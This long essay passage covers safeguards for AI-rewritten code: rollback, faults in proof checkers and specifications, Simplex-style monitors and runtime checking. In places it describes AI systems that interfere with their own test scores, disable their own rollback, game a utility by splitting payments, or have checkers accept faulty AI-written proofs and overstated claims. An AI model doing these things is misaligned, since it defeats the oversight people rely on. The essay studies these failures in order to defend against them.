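Cao and colleagues also estimated how much value is lost over ten days when programs fail without calling the agent, with the environment changing before the fourth day. In the online service, failing programs achieved 37% of their normal value if nothing called the agent, 56% with their own checks and 83% with a general monitor that learned what normal runs looked like. Perfect repairs would have raised the 56% by only about 3 percentage points. But the general monitor also reacted to harmless changes, and raised an alarm in about half the cases where the program was still working well.

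The exact rates are uncertain. Outside Seaquest, the researchers had few programs and few failures, and the plausible range for Kangaroo's 55% is 13% to 91%. Most of the Seaquest failures also came from a handful of changes. In AppWorld, the gap between noticing and repairing is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but it may be much smaller in some of the other tasks.

### How much depends on undoing a change

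Tests are good at catching rewrites that fail often or break a saved test case, but poor at catching rare faults, because an error budget doesn't remove the 3/n limit on what clean tests can show. The ledger that creates money could easily pass a test on thousands of typical transfers. Even if the test included a self-transfer that failed, a rule based on average performance would accept the rewrite if it fixed hundreds of other transfers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee puts no limit on catastrophic losses.

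Rewrites can also pass because they fit the tests better than the task. Statistical methods can correct for luck and the reuse of a benchmark, but not for a rewrite that interferes with its own score, because more tests would give the same wrong result. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permissions strictly outside the code that the system may change. This stops direct tampering, but a benchmark that differs from users' real tasks will still reward the wrong rewrites.

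Since some faults will pass any test, the safety of the approach depends mostly on detecting and undoing them afterward. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 rewrites, each with a 1% chance of containing a fault that the tests miss. On average, ten will contain such a fault. If the system can never undo a rewrite, all ten faults remain. If it detects and undoes nine out of ten, about one remains. If its checks detect only half, as in several of Cao and colleagues' tasks, about five remain.

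Rollback also works better for some kinds of change than for others. The Self-Healing Harness can delete one written rule and leave the rest. If engineers discover after a ledger's 60th rewrite that the 40th was faulty, they may have to go back to version 39 and lose 20 later improvements, some of which might not work without the faulty one. An archive preserves the old versions, and small, additive changes are easier to remove individually.

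Rollback still can't recover money that has left the bank, so *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends separate authorisation and spending limits for actions with serious consequences. A daily limit on the ledger's outgoing transfers would hold no matter how many faulty rewrites passed their tests, as long as the system couldn't rewrite the limit.

The same condition applies to rollback. Steunebrink warned that an AI system's values must become stable before it can stop people from switching it off. If a system disables its own rollback, its next mistake is permanent, so it would be too late to test that rewrite by trying it out. The code that restores old versions therefore needs protection from the rest of the system, and it is small enough to be a good candidate for proof.

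## Wrong axioms, wrong specifications and faulty proof checkers

Engineers could prove that the code for restoring old versions is correct and still find that it fails when they need it. A proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its axioms. An accepted proof can still mislead people in four ways:

1. An assumption is false where the program runs.
2. The specification omits or misstates what people wanted.
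3. Unproved code beneath or beside the program is faulty.
4. The proof checker accepts an invalid proof.

The evidence so far suggests that faulty proof checkers cause less trouble than the other sources of error, although they attract the most attention, perhaps because they are the most embarrassing.

### Assumptions that fail in use

The rewritten ledger that creates money on self-transfers passes a proof checker once its author adds the precondition that sender and receiver differ.

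Suppose Ann has a standing order that moves 30 a month from her savings account to whichever account she has marked as her main one. She then marks the savings account as her main account. The unverified standing-order program starts calling the transfer function with the same account as both source and destination, and Ann gains 30 every month. The proof is still valid, but the theorem doesn't cover these calls.

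An attempt to prove the standing-order program correct would have failed, because the program doesn't ensure that the two accounts are different. False preconditions are therefore most dangerous where unproved code calls proved code.

Other assumptions are about the program's surroundings. The proof of the old, correct ledger assumes that transfers never overlap. Suppose Ben has 50, and Ann and Carl each send him 30 at the same moment. Both transfers may read Ben's balance as 50 and then write 80. Ann and Carl have paid 60 in total but Ben has gained only 30, so 30 is lost.

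A real system failed in a similar way. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that run on several computers at once and have machine-checked proofs. One of them, Chapar, stores copies of data on several servers. Its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. When the network repeated an old update, the receiving server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but UDP does not behave that way.

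### What the specification leaves out

IronFleet, another of the three systems, includes a library that keeps copies of a service consistent. Because a network can deliver the same request twice, the library tracks the requests it has handled and ignores repeats. However, its specification didn't require this, so when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, the verifier still accepted the program.

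A repeated request could make a bank send Ann's payment of 30 to Ben twice. Their balances would go from 100 and 50 to 40 and 110. The total would still be 150, so the transfers would satisfy the rule that the sum must not change, even though Ann would be 30 short.

IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. They had proved linearizability, a standard consistency property that, as they understood it, doesn't include handling each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug because they thought the proof should have covered this behavior, which applications generally expect from such a library.

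The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement requires and what people want. No proof checker can measure it, because what people want isn't written in the formal language. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the official Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that the statement is the intended one.

Some misstatements are easy to notice because they can't be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a plausible Lean version that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anybody who tried to prove this version would get stuck and find out why. A statement that is too weak can still be proved, so trying to prove it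 doesn't reveal the mistake.

The goal of a self-modifying system can have the same kind of error. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber's warning about perfect optimisation towards a flawed utility function applies to the Gödel machine. Suppose a ledger's utility function counts completed payments. A rewrite that splits each payment of 30 into thirty payments of 1 could score much higher without moving any more money. The machine could correctly prove that this rewrite increases utility, and the sum rule would hold throughout. The machine can't be expected to repair the goal later, because it evaluates any new goal using the old one.

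One way to test a specification is to damage the program deliberately and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. In three IronFleet functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the handling of repeats and still passed verification. This is slow for a person to supervise, but an automated system could run thousands of attempts overnight.

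Another way is to prove unwelcome consequences of the specification. IronFleet came with a small counter application, and the researchers proved that its specification, combined with the library's, allowed a single operation to set the counter to any value. For the ledger, someone could prove that the sum rule alone allows Ann's payment to Ben to arrive in Carl's account, which would show the bank that it needs another rule.

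### From ordinary language to a theorem

Most requests for code changes are in ordinary language, and an AI system may write the formal statement as well as the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, Lean's acceptance may give no reason to trust the written proof. The AI can change the meaning of a step until Lean accepts it.

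Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This is a reason not to treat the Lean check as a check of the written argument, but it doesn't count against the theorem in Lean, which rests on its own proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still translate a particular text correctly. A proof about a code change therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI's summary of the proof is accurate.

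### Faults beneath and beside the proof

Lean-zip is the compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 attempt to break it. The experimenter told Claude to look for faults, after removing the theorems and documentation so that evidence of verification wouldn't make it give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults outside it.

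One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. When a program requests an array of n bytes, the runtime needs 24 more for its own records. It calculated n + 24 with 64-bit numbers. For the largest possible n, the sum is

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23

which wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes for an array of enormous stated size, and the next step could read a file into it and write past the end. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault, so it could affect any Lean program that requested an array of that size, with or without a proof.

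The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader used the size stated in a file without checking it against the file's real length, so a tiny file with a huge stated size made the program run out of memory and crash.

Proofs about complete compiled programs, like Claude's for open-source libraries, reduce this problem because they also cover the runtime code.

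### Where the bugs lay in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Most were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server applies an old update again when the network repeats it |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a request to take effect twice |
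| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover crashes |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules by which the servers agree on their data, and they are known to be hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. They found 12 in a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use, with at least one in each system. They caution against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that proof worked for the parts it covered.

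The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes them practical to test. The researchers built tests that repeat and reorder network messages, interrupt disk writes, and run the verifier on programs it should reject. These tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

One of the shim-layer bugs involved code generated from a proved function. In Verdi, a server that has been offline asks another for the entries it missed, and the function that lists them calls itself once per entry. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, these calls used up the memory set aside for them, and the server running the function crashed. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime.

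Verification can give a wrong result even when the verifier's logic has no errors. IronFleet's build tool had a bug that made it stop reading the verifier's output after the number of errors. If the underlying prover had crashed, that number could still be zero, and the tool would miss the crash message that came later. It would then accept any program, even one that asserted something plainly false. None of the serious tool bugs was in the parts that reason about proofs.

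### Why one contradiction proves everything

A false precondition about self-transfers affects only proofs that use it. A contradiction is much worse, because ordinary logic can derive every statement from it. Suppose a checker accepts both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement at all:

1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
2. P is also false, so the true part of "P or Q" must be Q.

If the contradiction is 0 = 1, arithmetic gets there even faster. Multiplying both sides by x gives 0 = x, and adding S to both sides gives

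S = S + x

For a self-transfer, S is the total before the faulty ledger runs and S + x is the total afterwards. Proving the faulty ledger correct required the equation S + x = S, which could not be derived before. Once a contradiction can be derived, a checker would accept a proof that the ledger never creates money and also a proof that it always does.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits derived a contradiction in Lean from a false axiom. Lean lets a proof use the result of running compiled code, and records an extra axiom when it does. For extreme input, the compiled form of one text-handling function gave a different result from its logical definition, so Lean could prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last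 Theorem, which Anthropic's agents had needed 13 million lines to prove.

Lean's kernel had worked correctly, because the conclusion followed from the axioms. When Trail of Bits had Lean list what the theorem depended on, the list included the extra axiom, so a careful reader would have been warned. The Lean team merged a fix for the associated memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

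A contradiction in a precondition does more limited damage. If the rewritten ledger required x to be both above and below zero, a checker would accept any postcondition for it, because no call could satisfy the precondition. Engineers can guard against this by asking for an example input that satisfies the precondition.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

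On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to Lean's kernel, which failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

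This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. An ordinary proof would not have triggered it, because Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the kernel's language, rejects the bad definition. The disproof used custom code to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such code, but de Moura argues that the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions, because an attacker can bypass the front end in other ways.

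Six days before the fix in the Collatz case, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists fixes for five faults that could make the kernel accept false statements, including the two from July.

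Rocq, the proof assistant behind Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, has had similar problems. AI-assisted searches found seven faults in its kernel. *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, a later entry in the public OSV vulnerability database, describes another, in which a consistency check could stay off while Rocq reported it as on. This allowed a proof of a contradiction that used no axioms, so listing the proof's axioms would not have exposed the fault.

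A fault affects only the proofs that rely on it, so these faults don't make existing proofs worthless. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without someone explicitly asking it to. But an automated search that keeps whatever the checker accepts will also keep any invalid proof the checker accepts. The Lean manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for both.

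### What a second checker adds

Lean users can recheck a proof with nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's official notes on the fix, states that nanoda doesn't have the kernel's bug. But the Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which seems to conflict with the notes.

Both are correct, because there were two unrelated faults. Nanoda checked the part of the definition that the official kernel skipped, but it failed to check a name somewhere else. The disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it in the part that the kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and a fix came out a week before anyone reported the kernel's fault. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen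 the report about nanoda.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel, because it had copied the kernel's method of handling these definitions.

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will accept one bad proof in a million. If one checker is a copy of the other, the figure stays at one in 1,000. If someone designs a proof to exploit a fault in each checker, as in the Collatz case, neither figure is a good estimate of the chance that both will accept it.

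The second checker still helps, because a false proof is then accepted only if both checkers have faults. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam's search found. This protection depends on the checkers being written separately and kept up to date.

Researchers can also prove that a checker is correct. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction.

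This proof has its own trusted base. It has to assume that a set theory is consistent, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The official kernel checked the proof, so another fault in that kernel could in principle have let an error through. The Lean compiler and runtime could also be faulty, as they were in the case of lean-zip.

To deal with the last problem, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so it is unlikely to let a bad proof pass both versions. The extra assurance doesn't make checking slower either, as con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Lean's main mathematical library. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, con-leche was one of the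 tools people used to check it.

### Proofs about the physical world

Better proof checkers do not prevent false assumptions, which are much harder to avoid when a theorem is about the physical world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist in software testing who has worked at Anthropic, objects that such proofs only move the problem into the world model, the formal description of how the system's surroundings behave.

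Consider a delivery robot that travels at 4 metres per second and can detect obstacles 5 metres ahead. If its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

4² / (2 × 4) = 2 metres

Leaving aside reaction time, engineers can prove that the robot always stops before hitting a stationary obstacle. On a wet floor that reduces braking to 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs 8 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but the outcome depended on whether the model covered wet floors, which the proof couldn't establish.

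In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a design for AI systems with such proofs. It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model. They accept that the guarantee is only relative to the model, but reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can allow for a range of possibilities, and people can inspect and criticise it because it is explicit.

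Engineers could assume only that the robot's brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. To stop within 5 metres in the worst case, the robot must travel no faster than √(2 × 1 × 5), or about 3.2 metres per second. The new proof covers wet floors but requires the robot to move more slowly. If the floor might be icy, the limit has to be lower still.

This seems a good answer where engineers can measure the relevant quantities and find a safe bound. It is much less convincing for a claim such as "this program's advice will never harm anyone", because nobody knows how to describe people's possible reactions in a way that covers them all and is still narrow enough for a useful proof. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is weakest against theorems such as the ledger's sum rule, which need a model of the computer but not of the customers.

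### Whether runtime checkers avoid these problems

Runtime checkers have the same problem with specifications as proofs do. If a network fault sends Ann's payment to Ben twice, a checker for the sum rule will raise no alarm, because the total hasn't changed. People may still discover the missing rule during live use if Ann complains, but only after she has lost the money.

False assumptions are different, because a runtime checker can detect when they fail, which a proof completed before deployment can't do. A checker that compares the two accounts in every transfer would raise an alarm at the first standing order from Ann's savings account to itself. In Chapar, a checker could number the messages and flag any repeat. Even if nobody had thought of either assumption, a checker for the property itself could detect the consequences, as the sum rule would with the standing order.

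Some false assumptions become visible too late. The robot may learn that the floor is wet only when it brakes for an obstacle.

A fault in a proof checker doesn't affect a runtime checker that takes its evidence from the running program. If an invalid proof had let the faulty ledger through, the sum rule would still flag the first self-transfer. But runtime checkers also need a trusted base, including their own code and the records they read. A memory error in the ledger could corrupt those records, and a checker built on the same faulty runtime could fail along with the program. A crashed checker also raises no alarms, much as IronFleet's build tool reported no errors after its prover stopped running. Engineers can run the checker on a separate machine and periodically feed it a known violation to confirm it still responds.

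### Four questions about a checked proof

Buzzard's article proposes four questions to ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard wrote the article after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, nearly half of them with some Lean code. Of 290 results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it.

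Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can take a lot of work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena Project reports that Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it turned out to be provable. This is good evidence that the statement is true, but weaker evidence that it is the intended theorem rather than a slightly different true one.

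Compiling a proof can be difficult too. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A company that required a proof of that size for every code change would have to run such a check many times a day.

Checking whether the code proves the stated theorem includes checking its axioms. Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem fails this check because of its extra axiom about compiled code. The Collatz disproof fails the check for kernel bugs, which users can do by running several up-to-date checkers.

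*The Footprint Moved*, published on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applies all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's claims of machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. Two files had stopped compiling under the latest version of Lean, and eight theorems now depended on a standard axiom that the site had said they didn't use. Thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files proved. The site has corrected those statements and listed twenty further discrepancies. In most of these, the file proves something about its own definition, but the page describes what that definition is meant to represent.

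This is a small sample from an unusual source, but the pattern matters for AI-written code changes. A company can automate the checks for compiling, axioms and kernel bugs and run them on every change. Somebody who knows what the program is for should judge whether the theorem is the one the company wanted, and the AI system that wrote the theorem shouldn't be the only one to judge this.

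## Proving a small part and monitoring the rest

A person can judge much more easily whether a theorem is the right one when it covers a small program with a simple job. This is one reason to prove only a small part of a system correct and have it supervise the rest. The small part can also stay the same while an AI system rewrites everything else, so nobody has to redo its proof after each change.

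### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a well-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

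Sha introduces the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the simplest example, sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow but easy to prove correct, and a much faster program might be too complicated to prove. Sha's system runs the fast program first and lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. A checker that has been proved correct then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the system sorts the list with bubble sort instead.

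For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take 499,500. The system sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this is true even if a person does the fast sorting. An AI system could therefore replace the fast program every hour without anyone writing a new proof. The ban on changing items is essential because a program could otherwise pass the check by returning an empty list.

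Most decisions in the physical world are harder to check. Nobody can tell from one turn of a steering wheel whether it was correct. Simplex uses an easier test. Before the car carries out a command from the complex controller, a proved monitor checks whether a simple, proved controller could still keep the car safe afterward. If it could, the monitor allows the command without establishing that it is correct. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

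Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example of the principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. A second controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the second can handle. Sha trusts the older laws because they have been used for more than 25 years, which is a different kind of evidence from a proof.

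### When the simple controller takes over

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of state. An admissible state breaks no safety rule. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car driving towards a wall 5 metres away at 20 metres per second is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

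The monitor has to act while the state is still recoverable, and it checks only at intervals. A common solution is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin, based on how far the state can move before the next check. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let g be the gap, v the speed, a the braking rate and τ the time between checks. The complex controller may continue only if

g ≥ v²/(2a) + vτ

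The first term is the distance the car needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it is

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The monitor checks every half second, so the car can travel another 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the next check. The simple controller must therefore start braking if the gap is less than 50 metres.

Suppose the gap is 52 metres. The monitor lets the complex controller continue, and at the next check the gap is 42 metres. The simple controller then brakes and stops the car with 2 metres to spare. If the monitor had used 40 metres as its limit and the gap had been 48 metres, the car would have been 38 metres away at the next check and would have hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. Checking every tenth of a second would reduce the margin needed from 10 metres to 2.

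The calculation holds only if the car doesn't speed up between checks. If the complex controller can accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, the car could cover 10.4 metres in the half second and then need 46.2 metres to stop. The limit would have to be 56.6 metres, unless the monitor also examined each command and rejected any that would speed the car up.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back. Without one, a car near the limit could alternate between braking and speeding up. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the monitor wait until the system has stabilised under the simple controller.

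### What Simplex depends on

The scheme needs a safe fallback. A car can often stop, but an aircraft can't stop in midair, so its simple controller has to be able to fly the plane. A bank with a new ledger could fall back on the old one. An AI agent that has sent a confidential file to a stranger has nothing to fall back on, so the monitor has to stop such a message before it leaves.

Sha lists three things that engineers must verify about the simple part:

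- A fault in the complex software can't corrupt it.
- It runs on time.
- It works correctly despite every fault that the design allows for.

The first two are easy to overlook, but even a correct braking program is useless if the complex controller can overwrite its memory or keep the processor too busy to run it.

The scheme also needs a correct model of recovery, just as the delivery robot's proof did. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so a simple controller that starts braking at 50 metres acts too late. If the model always assumed a wet road, the controller would start braking at 90 metres, even on dry days.

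Choosing these limits well takes much of the work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the switching rule is only as good as the engineers' description of the recoverable states. Some designs calculate more of that description while the system runs. Others check each proposed sequence of commands at runtime and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. The stored sequence is a good answer to the objection that proof may arrive too late, because the system always has something safe to do while it waits.

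The backup controller doesn't always need a proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that calculate in advance where the backup would take the system. If that path is safe, they store it and can return to the latest stored path at any time. The program that predicts the path then needs the proof instead of the backup controller.

Simplex suits systems with learned components because the complex controller can be a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it on the grounds that completely verifying realistic systems of this kind remains out of reach. Simplex is harder to apply to language-model agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) points out that these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than explicit errors in logic, and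 describes adapting methods like Simplex to them as an open question. The lack of a fallback may be an even bigger obstacle. A short formula describes the states from which a car can stop, but nobody has a similar formula for an agent that can send any message to anyone.

### Checking that a proof still applies

A vehicle on a wet road would be safer if it could detect that its model of the brakes was wrong. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a way to detect such errors. The method starts with a proof about a model of a physical system, derives the conditions under which the proof applies to the real system, and checks them as the system runs.

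Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the level x and sets the flow f, where a negative flow drains the tank. If m is the maximum level and the controller runs at least once every ε seconds, it may choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

In the model, the tank's level changes by exactly the flow f every second, and a proof shows that the level always stays between 0 and the tank's capacity m. If the tank can hold 10 litres, contains 9.8 and has a controller that runs every half second, the flow can be at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 litres per second.

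The simplest monitor would check whether the level is still below 10 litres, but by the time it raised an alarm the tank would have overflowed. Checking the loop invariant from the proof doesn't help either. Once the invariant is false, the proof no longer guarantees that even the proved controller can keep the tank safe. Mitsch and Platzer therefore use three other monitors:

- **The controller monitor** checks each decision before it takes effect. If unproved software asks for a flow of 0.9 at 9.8 litres, the level would reach 10.25, so the monitor substitutes a flow that the proof allows.
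- **The model monitor** compares the new level with the one the model predicts. If the level was 5 litres and the flow was 0.4 for half a second, it should now be 5.2. A reading of 5.4 means that something is wrong, such as a stuck valve.
- **The prediction monitor** allows for such deviations in advance. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.1, it lowers the limit at 9.8 litres from 0.4 to 0.3.

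*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of self-driving cars, explains why this works. A proof completed in advance shows that if the system starts in a state that satisfies the assumptions, every state the model can reach is safe. The monitor confirms that the model could have gone from the previous measurements to the current ones. Together, these show that the current state is safe.

Answering that question from scratch at every step would take too long because the model contains loops and differential equations. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to simplify the question beforehand. The prover removes every part that is always true, leaving arithmetic on the measured values. That arithmetic becomes the monitor, which comes with a proof that passing it is enough.

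A failed check means that the proof no longer applies, not that an accident has happened. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it was dropped. He keeps the proof simple by assuming in his model that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Every real ball loses speed, so it fails the check even though it stays below its starting height. Engineers who saw these failures would know to correct the model.

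The guarantee holds only if reality differs from the model by no more than a known amount. If the water could rise at any speed, no monitor could act in time. Inaccurate sensors are another difficulty, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that monitors can observe only in part. The monitors also need exact arithmetic, which processors don't provide. Platzer describes a tool called VeriPhy that translates the monitors into machine code, with a proof for each step.

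### A monitor for the ledger

The same idea works for the rewritten ledger. The proof of the sum rule failed only in the case where writing the sender's new balance also changes the receiver's. A program can check during each call that this doesn't happen.

One way is to read the receiver's balance again after the first write and compare it with the earlier copy. That takes another trip to the database, which the rewrite was supposed to save. Mitsch and Platzer point out that an easier condition is also a correct monitor if it implies the exact one. Here the easier condition is that the sender and receiver differ:

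```
if sender != receiver:
    fast_transfer(sender, receiver, x)
else:
    record_self_transfer(sender, x)
```

Comparing two account names doesn't require a database query. The proof covers every call that reaches `fast_transfer`. A self-transfer correctly leaves the balance unchanged, so Ann gains nothing when her standing order tries to pay her savings account from itself. Engineers can see from the record that another program is breaking the proof's assumption. The check acts before any money moves, so it has no detection delay, unlike a checker that adds up the balances afterwards.

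However, the easier condition implies the exact one only if no other transfer overlaps. Checking it would not stop Ann's payment to Ben from overwriting one that Carl makes at the same moment. Rereading the balance would catch some of these cases, but not a payment that arrived between the second reading and the final write. The ledger would need a database transaction to prevent overlaps, or another monitor to detect them.

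### Cedar's proved model and tested code

Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. When a user tries to open a document, Cedar's engine reads the rules and allows or denies the request. A mistake in the engine could expose private data in every application that uses Cedar. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how Cedar's developers combined proof with testing by writing the central parts twice.

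The first version is a model in Lean, designed to be short and readable. The second is the production code in Rust, which has to be fast and give helpful error messages. The model is 1,673 lines long, its proofs are 5,714, and the production code is 15,693. The developers proved seven properties of the model and then compared the two versions on random inputs.

| Part | Proved about the model | Only tested in the production code |
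|---|---|---|
| Decision engine | A request fails unless some rule permits it, and a rule that forbids it always wins | It gives the same answers as the model |
| Validator, which checks rules before use | Rules that it accepts never cause a type error | It gives the same verdicts as the model |
| Parser, which reads the text of the rules | Nothing, since it has no model | Printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule |

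The tests run for six hours a day on each target and usually try millions of inputs. They exposed 21 bugs. Ten appeared as disagreements between the model and the production code, and the other 11 came from tests of properties such as the one for the parser. The proofs exposed four more, all in the validator. One was an infinite loop that the random tests had missed because almost no input triggers it.

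A disagreement between the two versions doesn't show which one is wrong. In one case, the model had wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a piece of text differently, and the developers decided the feature was too confusing to keep.

The weak point is the link between the model and the production code. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their random tests missed. In one, the production code incorrectly implemented `in`, the operation that tests whether somebody belongs to a group. The theorem that forbidding rules always take precedence was still true of the model. But if the production code had failed to recognise an intern as a member of the interns' group, a rule forbidding interns to do something might not have applied.

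Better random inputs reduce this risk. Each test rule has a condition, and the developers found that 35.5% of the conditions in one typical run were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. They added a generator that lowered the share to 9.7% for comparable expressions.

The developers considered proving the Rust code directly, but the tools of the time couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. This is probably less of an obstacle now, since Claude has written a Python interpreter in Rust with a proof that it follows its specification.

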